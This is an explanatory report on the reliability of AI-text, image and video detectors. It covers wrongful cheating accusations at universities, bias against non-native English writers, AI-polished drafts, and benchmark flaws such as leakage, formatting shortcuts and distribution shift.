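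Internal documents from Australian Catholic University listed nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% involving AI, according to Y94's *University Wrongly Accused Students Of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software*. One nursing student spent six months under investigation with "results withheld" on her transcript, which could have kept her out of graduate jobs. The deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigating them. The university later stopped using the detector because it was ineffective.

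This quarter is a share of referrals rather than of human-written papers, so it isn't a false positive rate either. It is closer to the share of accusations that were wrong, but investigators may have dismissed some cases for lack of proof and upheld others based on the same detector score. The referrals also included cases unrelated to AI.

The University of Waterloo switched off Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025. The university's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) gives reasons including cost, research on bias and unreliability, and the university's own tests, in which the detector scored human text as 100% AI "in more than one instance". The university doesn't say how many texts it tested, so the error rate could be alarming, such as two in 20, or lower than Turnitin claims, such as two in 2,000.

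Waterloo cites *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023), a comparison of 14 tools, as evidence that detectors are unreliable, while Turnitin cites it as evidence that its own detector makes no false accusations. It contains support for both claims. None of the tools caught every AI document after manual editing or machine paraphrasing, but Turnitin was the only one to classify all 18 unedited AI documents correctly. The tool from Content at Scale, a company later renamed Workado, missed all 36 AI documents in the test. Because the tools differ so much, an average across them is weak evidence about any one of them.

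In a briefing for universities, the law firm Steptoe describes *Newby v. Adelphi University*, a court case over a Turnitin score. A professor ran an undergraduate's essay through Turnitin and got a score of 100%. Adelphi held a hearing, recorded a violation and rejected the student's appeal. The student then sued under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging arbitrary decisions. On 28 January 2026 the court refused to dismiss the suit and concluded that Adelphi's finding was without merit because the university had failed to consider the student's evidence. In Steptoe's account, the court based its ruling on Adelphi's procedure and did not estimate how often Turnitin is wrong.

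### Students writing in a second language

Much of the worry about unfair accusations goes back to one experiment from the first months after ChatGPT's release. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written as practice for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, compared with about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one.

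The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language. To test whether word choice was responsible, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, and the average share flagged as AI-written fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. The first result is good evidence that plain wording triggered the flags, because detectors flagged fewer essays even though AI had changed them. The second is weaker evidence, because the detectors may have been responding to ChatGPT's rewriting rather than to the simpler words.

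Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, already an old model. Schnell warns that the findings may not carry over to current systems, but people still cite them as if they did. In August 2026 Do, who runs an education technology company, opened an article for British universities with the 61% figure, then wrote that the false positive rate is "worst precisely on the writing of students who learned English later".

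Turnitin was not among the seven detectors. In its response, Turnitin pointed out that all 91 essays had fewer than 150 words, too few for its product to score. It then ran its own comparison on up to 2,000 texts for each combination of language background and length. For essays of at least 300 words, it found no significant difference between native and non-native writers. For essays of 150 to 300 words, the gap was larger and the false positive rates were well above the 1% target. The company's white paper gives figures for the longer essays:

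| Turnitin version | FPR, non-native writers | FPR, native writers |
|---|---|---|
| First (April 2023) | 1.35% | 1.30% |
| Second (December 2023) | 0.86% | 0.87% |

Turnitin ran these tests on its own product, and most of the texts by non-native English writers were short school-style exercises. The company says it could not find a public collection of full-length university work by both native and non-native writers.

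In an independent study of GPTZero on real applications, Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false positive rate among international applicants in the years before ChatGPT, or among those who had to submit English test scores. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. The older essays suggest that most of this difference comes from how much the two groups used AI, rather than from bias in the detector. Still, the study could have missed a modest bias. If about half of the 7,462 applications date from the older cycles, the 0.8% of applicants whom GPTZero wrongly flagged come to only about 30 people. Applicants to a selective American master's programme also probably write better English than many first-year students, so the result may not apply to those students.

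Free detectors have a worse record. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) used 135,389 manuscripts by non-native academics, each saved before and after a native speaker at the editing company Wordvice corrected it. They ran 13 open-source detectors on the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022. At the default settings, false positive rates on the unedited versions ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple predictability score, with Fast-DetectGPT at 25% and the old RoBERTa classifier at 93%. A detector that flags everything probably has its threshold in the wrong place, but a user who downloads it and keeps the default settings would get the same result.

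Professional editing lowered the false positive rate of the detector MAGE from 17% to 8% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's to 32%. Hiring an editor could therefore make a student more or less likely to be falsely flagged, depending on the detector. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, and the study did not test Turnitin or any other commercial detector.

Two more studies found differences between groups. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that writers' English proficiency and language environment consistently affected the accuracy of the detectors it tested. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open-source detectors on about 4,000 American school essays by English learners and as many by other pupils. The paper is not entirely clear about what its recall figures measure. If they are the share of human essays that a detector recognised as human, as its discussion suggests, Desklib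 wrongly flagged 23% of the English learners' essays and 15% of the others, while RADAR flagged 37% and 35%. The gap between groups is far smaller than in 2023, but both detectors made too many errors to be used on any pupil's work at those settings.

### Drafts that a chatbot has polished

If a student writes an essay and asks a chatbot to improve the wording, the vendors' definitions mostly count the result as AI writing. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that AI has rewritten, according to Isley and colleagues. Turnitin's score covers text that AI tools "generated or modified". Turnitin says its detector mostly did not flag Grammarly's spelling and grammar corrections in its own tests, but will probably flag text from Grammarly's paraphrasing feature. A university may allow all of these uses, ban them all or leave the decision to each instructor.

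The choice can greatly change a detector's measured error, as an experiment by Karr and colleagues on journal abstracts shows. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash produce new versions of each abstract. In one condition, the model saw only the abstract and polished its prose. In another, it wrote a fresh abstract from the body of the article. Neither detector had flagged the originals of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the polished versions and 97.4% of the fresh ones, while GPTZero flagged 37.6% and 84.3%.

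The error rates below combine the three groups of 306 texts, with the polished abstracts counted as AI texts under a ban on polishing and as human texts otherwise:

| Rule on AI polishing | Detector | FPR | TPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Pangram | 0% | 81% | 87% |
| Banned | GPTZero | 0% | 61% | 74% |
| Allowed | Pangram | 32% | 97% | 78% |
| Allowed | GPTZero | 19% | 84% | 82% |

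Pangram is more accurate than GPTZero if AI use is banned but less accurate if AI polishing is allowed, because it is more sensitive to AI wording. Both detectors' scores are the same under either rule. Changing the threshold doesn't help much. Pangram flagged 85% of the polished versions of abstracts from 2023 to 2025 at a threshold of 0.4, and 80% at 0.6.

In *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, Du and Koga (2025) discuss a study by Wang and colleagues with similar results in medicine. In that study, 97% to 100% of human-written letters were classified as human. After ChatGPT polished them, 75% to 85% were flagged, though only 15% to 25% with high confidence.

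Some products have a middle label for mixed text, but testers have to decide how to count it. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* counted any label other than "fully human" as a success on AI-rewritten abstracts. Pangram's miss rates were 27% and 45% by this count, and they would have been the same or higher if only its full "AI" label had counted.

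Karr and colleagues argue that honest editing now carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. When they ran all the abstracts through Undetectable AI, a humanizer, Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of the AI versions. Their comparison is fair for these tools and texts, but it may not hold in general. In the Chicago study, Pangram caught nearly all of the longer passages that another humanizer had rewritten. Karr and colleagues also didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, and a student whose humanized work no longer makes sense may fail anyway.

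Calling the polished versions "honest editing" is also generous, because many universities would forbid the kind of rewriting involved. Gemini was instructed to make the prose sound more human-like and to make at least some changes, which weren't limited to grammar. The flag rate for light corrections could be much lower. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested published abstracts instead of student essays and didn't look at any actual punishments. Its title fits best where a university allows AI rewriting. Under a strict ban, the same data are more favorable to detection, because two detectors had no false positives on 306 older abstracts and one of those detectors caught four-fifths of the AI versions.

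### Should universities keep using detectors?

One argument for keeping detectors is that AI writing has become common. According to Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026), 19.4% of higher-education submissions in the United States score above 80% on the company's detector, compared with 9.8% in Britain and 10.2% in Australia. If fewer than 1% of human papers score that high, then at most about one in 19 of the flagged American papers is fully human. This estimate depends on Turnitin's own false positive rate, and some of the flagged papers were ones where the instructor had allowed AI. But surveys also point to growing use. In one cited by Do, the share of British undergraduates who put AI text directly into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026.

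Undetected cheating also harms honest students. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* describes them as the real victims, since they get the same credit as those who cheat. Instructors who lose access to a detector may still accuse students based on their own impressions. Davis cites research in which even experts wrongly flagged at least 4% of human texts, a higher rate than Turnitin claims for its detector.

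The usual compromise of treating a score as one piece of evidence among several has often failed in practice. Turnitin tells customers not to act on a score alone, and Washington State had a rule against doing so, yet a third of the university's AI hearings collapsed because there was no other evidence. Students are poorly placed to respond because they can't see Turnitin's report unless an instructor shares it, and the score, unlike a plagiarism match, doesn't point to a source they could check. Davis also cites privacy law and students' rights over their work as reasons not to upload it to outside detectors.

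Whether a second piece of evidence adds much depends on what it is. For a flagged paper and further evidence $E$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{AI} \mid \text{flag}, E)}{\Pr(\text{human} \mid \text{flag}, E)} = \frac{b}{1-b} \cdot \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} \cdot \frac{\Pr(E \mid \text{AI}, \text{flag})}{\Pr(E \mid \text{human}, \text{flag})}$$

where $b$ is the base rate. If $E$ is an instructor's sense that the prose is bland and predictable, the last fraction may be close to 1, because human papers that get flagged tend to be bland and predictable too. The instructor would mostly be counting the same evidence twice. A document history that shows the essay growing over several days is different, since it doesn't depend on the style of the final text. Karr and colleagues recommend drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation of the work for this purpose.

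A university can win such a case without a detector. In *Yang v. Neprash*, which Steptoe contrasts with the Adelphi case, the University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student after a professor noticed that his exam answers didn't match his earlier writing and contained ideas the course hadn't covered. The court dismissed the student's complaint in October 2025 because he had received detailed notice of the allegations, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal.

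Universities that want to keep a detector could measure its false positive rate on their own students. Turnitin will score old assignments if someone resubmits them, so a university could run 10,000 essays from before ChatGPT and count the flags. A true rate of 0.5% would produce about 50 flags and a rate of 2% about 200, so the count would show which row of the Washington State table is closest to the university's actual rate. With records of students' language backgrounds, the same test could check for bias in real coursework. Neither Davis's memo nor Waterloo's notice reports such a test. Universities would have to repeat it when Turnitin changes the detector, and it couldn't settle whether a polished draft is acceptable, because that depends on what the university allows.

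## Can a detector score well without detecting AI content?

Most published accuracies come from benchmarks, where the human and AI texts can differ in ways that have nothing to do with who or what wrote them. A detector that relies on those differences can score close to 100% on the benchmark and be nearly useless elsewhere. A university could instead test its detector on old student essays, the kind of writing it would check in use.

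Leakage means that the detector, or the person building it, has information during the test that would not be available in use. If some of the test essays were also in the training data, for instance, the detector may label them correctly because it has memorised them. A shortcut is a feature that happens to separate AI-generated from human-made items in a particular dataset, like the stray spaces that Adam and colleagues found in a collection of scientific papers. Separating the training and test data more strictly removes leakage but not shortcuts, because a feature like the stray spaces appears in both sets.

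Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, use "leakage" more broadly to mean any misleading pattern, including shortcuts, that comes from how people collected, sampled or processed their data.

### How answers leak into a test

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 papers that documented errors in machine-learning research across 17 fields, including medicine and satellite imaging. All 22 reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected studies. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. These are minimum counts, because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers that reported failures.

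Kapoor and Narayanan also redid the analysis for one field. Political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in every paper in their review that made this claim, and the advantage disappeared when they corrected the leakage.

AI detection benchmarks allow the same mistakes, although AI detection isn't on the Princeton list. The simplest mistake is to have copies of one item in both the training and test data. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of security research that uses language models, reports leakage in 57% of the papers it reviewed. In an experiment it describes, the F1 scores of programs that look for flaws in code rose almost linearly with the share of the test set in their training data. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) reports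 that duplicates raised scores by up to 26% for programs that find passwords and keys in code.

Duplicates seem to matter less in at least some AI-text benchmarks. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) studied the M4 benchmark, whose collection of abstracts from the preprint site arXiv stores each human abstract five times, once for each AI model. When they retrained two classifiers with all copies of a text on the same side of the split, the classifiers' average scores over ten collections fell by only 0.005 and 0.006. On the M4 abstracts, however, one classifier's score fell from 0.740 to 0.687. Voznyuk and Grabovoy attribute this drop to variation between training runs, though that is hard to confirm with three runs.

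Training and test items can also share a source without being copies. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that made a claim about new patients but had tissue images from the same patient in both sets. The equivalent in AI detection would be to train on a human news story and test on an AI version of it. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between detectors that used the RAID benchmark. RAID avoids this problem by keeping each human document and all its AI versions in the same set. But its human documents came from public datasets, and the organisers gave contestants the links. A detector trained on the human test documents might give them unusually low scores, which would lower the threshold for a 5% false positive rate and let the detector catch more AI text. Dugan and colleagues consider this unlikely because the test documents are a tiny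 fraction of those datasets.

Tuning on the test set is another form of leakage. Developers choose features, settings or a threshold after seeing how each choice affects the test score. The very low threshold that Jabarian and Imas found for Originality.ai is an example.

A detector may also get information in testing that it wouldn't have in use. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. A text detector that was given the prompt behind each AI essay would have a similar advantage.

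### A benchmark that a search for two spaces can solve

Voznyuk and Grabovoy focus on shortcuts and examined ten collections of scientific writing from six published resources. Each collection pairs human abstracts, introductions or peer reviews with ones that AI models wrote from scratch. They trained a logistic regression on 27 surface features, such as average word length and the rates of commas, capitals and line breaks. None of the features records which words a text uses.

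They scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for human texts and AI texts. On an evenly split test, a perfect detector gets 1 and a program that gives every text the same label gets 0.333. They then removed the formatting differences and retrained the classifier.

| Collection | Macro-F1, original text | Macro-F1, formatting removed |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 |
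| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 |
| Seven others | 0.833 to 0.959 | 0.831 to 0.954 |

The high scores on the arXiv abstracts come from line breaks and spaces. The human abstracts kept the line wrapping of their source, typically 76 characters per line, while the AI models returned each abstract without line breaks. In the SemEval-2024 collection, every human abstract contains a double space, but only 2.0% of the AI abstracts do. A program that labels a text human whenever it contains a double space is therefore about 99% accurate.

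M4 had the same flaw, and so did SemEval-2024, because it built on M4's data. In COLING-2025, the next benchmark in the series, the double spaces no longer separate the classes, but 91% of the human abstracts still contain line breaks, compared with 26% of the AI ones.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy write that their simple classifier matches or beats the winners of the contests that used these benchmarks, but the scores aren't directly comparable. The SemEval-2024 winner's 0.975 is its accuracy on the whole contest, which included other kinds of text and AI models that contestants hadn't trained on. The simple classifier was trained and tested on the same collection. Its score shows how easy that collection is, but not that the winning systems relied on spaces.

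A language model first splits text into pieces with a program called a tokenizer. Some tokenizers discard line breaks and repeated spaces, so detectors that use them get no information about that spacing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained two similar classifiers on the arXiv abstracts. RoBERTa, whose tokenizer keeps the spacing, scored at least 0.995 on all three collections, while DeBERTa, whose tokenizer discards it, scored between 0.69 and 0.77. Anyone who compared the two on these benchmarks would conclude that RoBERTa was far better at detecting AI text.

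### Do real detectors use the shortcut?

To find out, Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the formatting of AI texts without changing a word, and checked whether detectors changed their verdicts. They took 500 AI texts from each collection and made two versions of each. One imitates the line breaks, spacing, quotation marks and dashes of the human texts in that collection. The other is a placebo, which imitates the formatting of the AI texts. The placebo matters because a detector might react to any change in formatting. If $s$ is the detector's score and $N$ the number of AI texts, the effect of human formatting comes to

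$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[s\left(x_i^{\text{AI format}}\right) - s\left(x_i^{\text{human format}}\right)\right]$$

A detector that ignores formatting has a $\Delta$ of zero. Voznyuk and Grabovoy also measured how often formatting reversed a correct verdict. Of the AI texts that a detector had correctly flagged, they took the share it no longer flagged with human formatting and subtracted the share it no longer flagged with the placebo. They tested three public detectors, none of which had been trained on these benchmarks. The figures below are averages over the three arXiv collections.

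| Detector | AI texts caught originally | Correct flags reversed | Fall in score ($\Delta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT detector released with the HC3 dataset | 38% | 49% | 0.225 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 44% | 31% | 0.132 |
| RADAR | 27% | 12% | −0.004 |

Almost half of the HC3 detector's correct flags depended on how the lines were wrapped. The paper's abstract gives the share of reversed decisions as 20% to 27%, but in the results table that share is 42% to 58%, and the fall in score is 0.20 to 0.27. The fall in score is the fairer measure, because the share of reversed decisions counts only the AI texts that the detector caught. A weak detector may catch mainly those with the most machine-like formatting, which would exaggerate the effect. Judging by the fall in score, RADAR doesn't rely on formatting at all.

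IDMGSP, a set of paper introductions, is a good control because it reverses the pattern. In it, 24% of the AI texts contain line breaks and none of the human ones do. The HC3 detector lost 42% of its correct flags on this set when the texts were given AI formatting, but only 8% when they were given human formatting. It apparently treats line breaks as a sign of human writing, whoever wrote the text. Giving human texts AI formatting changed at most 2% of any detector's correct verdicts, so this shortcut leads detectors to miss AI text rather than wrongly flag human text.

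Removing the formatting before training helped, but the classifiers still did much worse on unfamiliar text. The RoBERTa classifiers that scored at least 0.995 on the arXiv abstracts got 0.333 on four collections without the formatting difference, because they gave every text the same label. After training on cleaned text, they averaged 0.652 on those four, and their scores on the arXiv abstracts fell by 0.225. Across all ten collections, the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar text shrank from 0.320 to 0.216, but about 70% of that reduction came from lower scores on familiar text.

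### Compressed photographs

Image benchmarks have a similar flaw. GenImage's real photographs are JPEG files from ImageNet, an older collection, and JPEG compression leaves faint marks. Its AI images are uncompressed PNG files. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists five other datasets with much the same difference.

A standard classifier began to mistake GenImage's AI images for photographs when the images were compressed. It may have been detecting JPEG files, but compression might also have erased real traces of AI. A second test used photographs of faces, which contain no such traces. A version of the classifier recognised 80.5% of them as real when they were uncompressed, 94.8% after light compression, and all of them after heavy compression, an increase that the loss of AI traces can't explain.

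Image size was another clue. AI models produce pictures in a few fixed sizes, while ImageNet's photographs vary in size. The classifiers made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the AI images they had trained on. Grommelt and colleagues then retrained on pictures with the same compression and similar sizes. Average accuracy across AI models rose from 72% to 83%, even though the training set shrank from 320,000 images to about 75,000. Accuracy fell by about seven points on one AI model whose pictures were the same size as those in training, presumably because the size clue had been helping there.

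BitMind's detector did much better on GenImage than on Deepfake-Eval-2024. Compression and size could explain part of that difference, but so could newer image generators, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

A falling score after compression can mean two things. The compression may have destroyed the evidence, or the detector may be treating compression itself as evidence. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, separate the two by looking at which way the scores move. If the evidence has gone, the detector becomes less certain, so the scores of real images rise and those of AI images fall. If the detector uses compression as a clue, both groups move in the same direction. The measure is

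$$\text{bias} = \left|\overline{\Delta}_{\text{real}} + \overline{\Delta}_{\text{AI}}\right|$$

where each $\overline{\Delta}$ is the average change in score after compression. Ricker and colleagues checked it on three copies of one classifier. The copy that saw varied compression on both real and AI images in training had a bias of 0.05, averaged over different strengths of compression. The copy that saw compression only on real images had a bias of 1.06, and the one that saw it only on AI images 0.88.

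They then tested six published detectors on compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to black and white, and found bias in all six. Accuracy can hide this bias. On one pair of datasets, a detector called AIDE became slightly more accurate as compression increased, even though its scores for all images moved towards "real".

Developers can avoid differences in size, format and content between real and AI images by making each AI image from a real photograph. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* that a detector may then learn the traces of the one program that made the copies. In their tests, changing that program changed which kinds of AI images the detector was good at finding.

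### Which collection did the video come from?

A detector can score well on some video benchmarks without analysing the images, by using information about how the files are stored. To save space, a video file stores some frames whole and others as changes from neighbouring frames, and it labels each frame with its type. In *Where the Real Clips Came From*, Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted the frames of each type in clips from four benchmarks. These counts alone separated real from AI-generated clips with AUROCs of 0.999, 0.997, 0.893 and 0.839. One reason is length. In GenVidBench, a typical real clip has 250 frames and a typical generated one has 16. When they re-encoded all clips in the same way and compared clips of equal length, the AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.63.

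This re-encoding had very different effects on two published detectors. Cakiroglu and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the features each detector extracts. The AUROC on the same GenVidBench clips fell from 0.85 to 0.60 with ReStraV's features, but only from 0.995 to 0.971 with WaveRep's final scores. ReStraV reads some frames twice when a video has a low frame rate, and in the original files this happened only with generated clips. WaveRep's scores also reached an AUROC of 0.98 on a second benchmark, although WaveRep had trained on output from two of the five AI models there.

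The pictures themselves can also reveal where a clip came from. Most benchmarks take their real videos from one or two collections, so a detector could score well by learning what those collections look like. Cakiroglu and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to tell one collection of real videos from another, with no AI-generated videos involved. Classifiers that used only the motion data stored in the files had AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.98, depending on which two collections were compared.

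This can cause false positives. The team set thresholds that gave a 5% false positive rate on one benchmark's real clips, then tested the detectors on other collections of real clips. A classifier built on WaveRep's internal features, rather than its final scores, flagged 81% of the real clips in the MSR-VTT collection when fitted on GenVidBench, and all of them when fitted on another benchmark. MSR-VTT is an extreme case because the version tested runs at three frames a second, which makes its clips resemble generated video. Choosing new thresholds using real videos from the target collection brought false positive rates back to about 5%. With the new thresholds, the classifier using WaveRep's features still caught 99% of generated clips, but the one using ReStraV's features caught only 22%.

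### Shortcuts and real differences in style

A simple cue can still be legitimate. In two of Voznyuk and Grabovoy's sources, GPABench2 and CHEAT, the human and AI abstracts have the same formatting, yet the 27-feature classifier scores between 0.83 and 0.94. It relies mainly on average word length, because ChatGPT used different words from the human scientists. A useful test is whether a difference would remain if one person had collected and saved both sets of texts in the same way. Word length would still differ, though the double spaces would be gone.

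A real difference between human and AI text can still be limited to certain models or prompts. All the AI abstracts in these two sources come from ChatGPT, so text from another model or a different prompt might not show the same word lengths. Some people also write like ChatGPT, which is why detectors flagged the TOEFL essays for their plain vocabulary.

Some cues are hard to classify as either a habit of AI models or an artifact of the dataset. In RAID, every AI-written recipe has numbered steps and every human-written one is in paragraphs. AI models do tend to number the steps, but many human recipes have numbered steps too, so the lack of such human recipes in RAID probably reflects how the recipes were collected or stored.

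RAID also provides the best evidence that shortcuts sometimes matter little. The contest's top two detectors caught more than 99% of its AI text at a 5% false positive rate, and the organisers suspected that cues like these had made the task easy. They removed the most obvious ones by hand and trained a RoBERTa classifier on the data before and after cleaning. Its score fell from 92.67 to 89.67. The organisers don't say which measure they used, but if it is the percentage of correct answers, errors rose by about 40%, from 7.3% to 10.3%. The drop is still far smaller than on the arXiv abstracts.

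Dugan and colleagues say they don't yet know whether such cues explain the high scores. They removed only the worst cases, and an average over eight kinds of text could hide a large effect in one kind. But Pangram, which came second, standardises the formatting of every text before classifying it. This probably removes some of the cues, and Pangram still caught 99.3% of the AI-generated texts.

### Cheap ways to expose a bad benchmark

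*Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (2024), an earlier survey that Voznyuk and Grabovoy co-wrote, reports that every dataset it analysed failed at least one of its quality tests. The easiest way to check for many such flaws is to train a simple classifier on features that shouldn't matter, such as spacing, file size or frame counts. If it scores about as well as the detectors, the benchmark can't show that they detect AI. Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend publishing this classifier's score with every new benchmark. In their ten collections, the score closely tracked how much the HC3 detector relied on formatting, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The score did not predict how badly classifiers trained on a collection would do elsewhere, so detectors trained on a benchmark that passes this check may still perform poorly on other data.

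A detector's developers can save all test items in the same format, run the detector again and report both scores. If the score falls, Ricker and colleagues' method can show whether the detector was relying on the format or whether re-saving removed real evidence of AI generation. Few developers check for such problems. Of 20 recent papers on video detection that Cakiroglu and colleagues surveyed, one fully examined the clues in the file format and none fully tested whether its real sources could be told apart from one another. That test requires real material from at least two labelled sources, which only one of the survey's four benchmarks supplied. Running the detector on real items from an unrelated collection is simpler and gives a false positive rate directly.

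A text search is a good first check for leakage. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes deleting every training text that shares a run of 30 tokens with a test text. This catches copies but not two texts on the same topic from the same prompt, so benchmark makers also need to record the source of each item and keep related items in the same split.

Someone should also check the test set's labels, because wrong labels can make a good detector look bad. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that in one test set from the DetectRL benchmark, 336 of the 1,008 texts labelled as human were actually machine-written. Comparing short runs of letters with the original documents was enough to confirm this. A detector that classified every text in that set correctly would appear to have a false positive rate of 33%.

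## Why does a detector that passed a fair test fail later?

A detector tested on a benchmark with no leaks, shortcuts or wrong labels can still make more errors in use, because the texts it checks will differ from those in the test. AI companies release new models, and users submit work on other subjects and in other genres. The writers are also a different mix of people, and some of them edit AI drafts before handing them in. The base rate can change too.

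Statisticians distinguish several kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the texts change, but any given text would still deserve the same label. In label shift, only the base rate changes. In concept shift, the same text deserves a new label, as when a university starts to allow AI polishing. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) calls the effect of new AI models "generative distribution drift" and treats it as covariate shift that follows AI companies' updates.

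### The same detector at a different college

An overall error rate is an average over groups, weighted by how common each group is. Let $w_g$ be the share of human texts that come from writers in group $g$, $v_m$ the share of AI texts that come from model $m$, and $b$ the base rate. Then

$$\text{error} = (1-b)\sum_g w_g\,\text{FPR}_g \;+\; b\sum_m v_m\,(1-\text{TPR}_m)$$

The weights depend on where people use the detector, and they can change while the detector stays the same. A group missing from the test had a weight of zero there, so its error rate could be anything without affecting the test result.

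Take an invented detector that wrongly flags 0.3% of texts by writers in group A and 4.3% of texts by writers in group B. If 5% of the human texts in the test come from group B, the published false positive rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.3\% + 0.05 \times 4.3\% = 0.5\%$$

At a college where 40% of students belong to group B, it is

$$0.60 \times 0.3\% + 0.40 \times 4.3\% = 1.9\%$$

The college gets almost four times as many false flags as it would expect from the published figure, although the detector hasn't changed and the test contained no mistakes. About nine in ten of those flags are on texts from group B. A test on 1,000 human texts might not have revealed the problem, because only 50 would come from group B and the detector would wrongly flag about two of them. If the developer used a larger sample and published the false positive rate for each group, the college could calculate its own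 rate from the number of its students in each group.

### New subjects and genres

In real tests the differences between groups can be much larger. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained four simple classifiers on 30 measurable features of a text, such as the variation in sentence length. They used data from two 2025 contests, PAN and COLING. PAN has essays, news and fiction, and COLING covers more genres. Classifiers trained on PAN had F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.97 on PAN's test texts but only 0.67 to 0.77 on COLING's. Those trained on COLING did about as well on PAN (0.78 to 0.83) as on COLING (0.76 to 0.80).

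Training on more varied text may have helped, but the COLING classifiers already performed poorly on COLING texts, so their performance had little room to fall. On 10,000 of those texts, the best classifier wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human ones, a false positive rate of 74%. Its F1 was still about 0.81, but a program that flagged everything would have scored 0.77. PAN's human texts include fiction from Project Gutenberg (an archive of mostly old books) and passages whose writers had deliberately disguised their style, so a classifier could do well on PAN by recognising unusual human prose.

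Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, removed many formatting differences before training their classifiers, so their evidence is cleaner. They took 3,000 human texts from each of four sources: scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven language models then wrote counterparts using six kinds of prompt, producing 504,000 AI texts. They trained a separate classifier for each combination of source, model and prompt, so they could change one factor at a time.

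Classifiers were nearly perfect when the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts. Changing to one kind of prompt lowered accuracy to between 80% and 89%, while other prompt changes had little effect. Classifiers trained on text from the Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text from Llama. Accuracy was lowest when the source changed. Classifiers trained on abstracts were right on as few as 57% of news texts, where guessing would give 50%.

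Xia and colleagues then looked for features of language that might explain these losses. They measured 80 of them, including how often verbs are in the past tense. For each feature $f$, they calculated how far the difference between human and AI text had shifted from training to test:

$$\Delta_f = (f_{\text{human}} - f_{\text{AI}})_{\text{train}} - (f_{\text{human}} - f_{\text{AI}})_{\text{test}}$$

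They then correlated the shift with accuracy. When the AI model changed, the strongest overall correlation for classifiers built on DeBERTa was 0.42, for past-tense verbs, which corresponds to about 17% of the variation in accuracy. For classifiers built on RoBERTa, the strongest was 0.39, for the pronoun "it". Some correlations within a single source and model exceeded 0.7, but each is the highest of 80 calculated from a small table of results, so chance has probably inflated them.

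After a strict correction for testing so many features, 15 features for DeBERTa and 28 for RoBERTa still correlated with accuracy across AI models. None did across sources, where the losses were largest. This may be partly because the paper defines the shift from news to abstracts as equal in size and opposite in sign to the shift from abstracts to news. If a change in a feature lowered accuracy equally in both directions, the two effects would cancel out and the correlation would be zero.

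### One threshold for every kind of text

A detector may still rank texts well on a new subject while its threshold ends up in the wrong place. Baidya and colleagues give a clear example in their test of classifiers on two collections of questions and answers. When they moved a RoBERTa classifier from the ChatGPT collection to the other one, its AUROC fell only from 0.999 to 0.974, but its accuracy fell from 97% to 80%. The average score of human answers had risen from 0.06 to 0.41, which pushed many of them over the threshold of 0.5. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 89% to 57%. (The paper's abstract puts every classifier's AUROC at 0.994 or higher on familiar text, but its tables give DeBERTa 0.991 and 0.953.)

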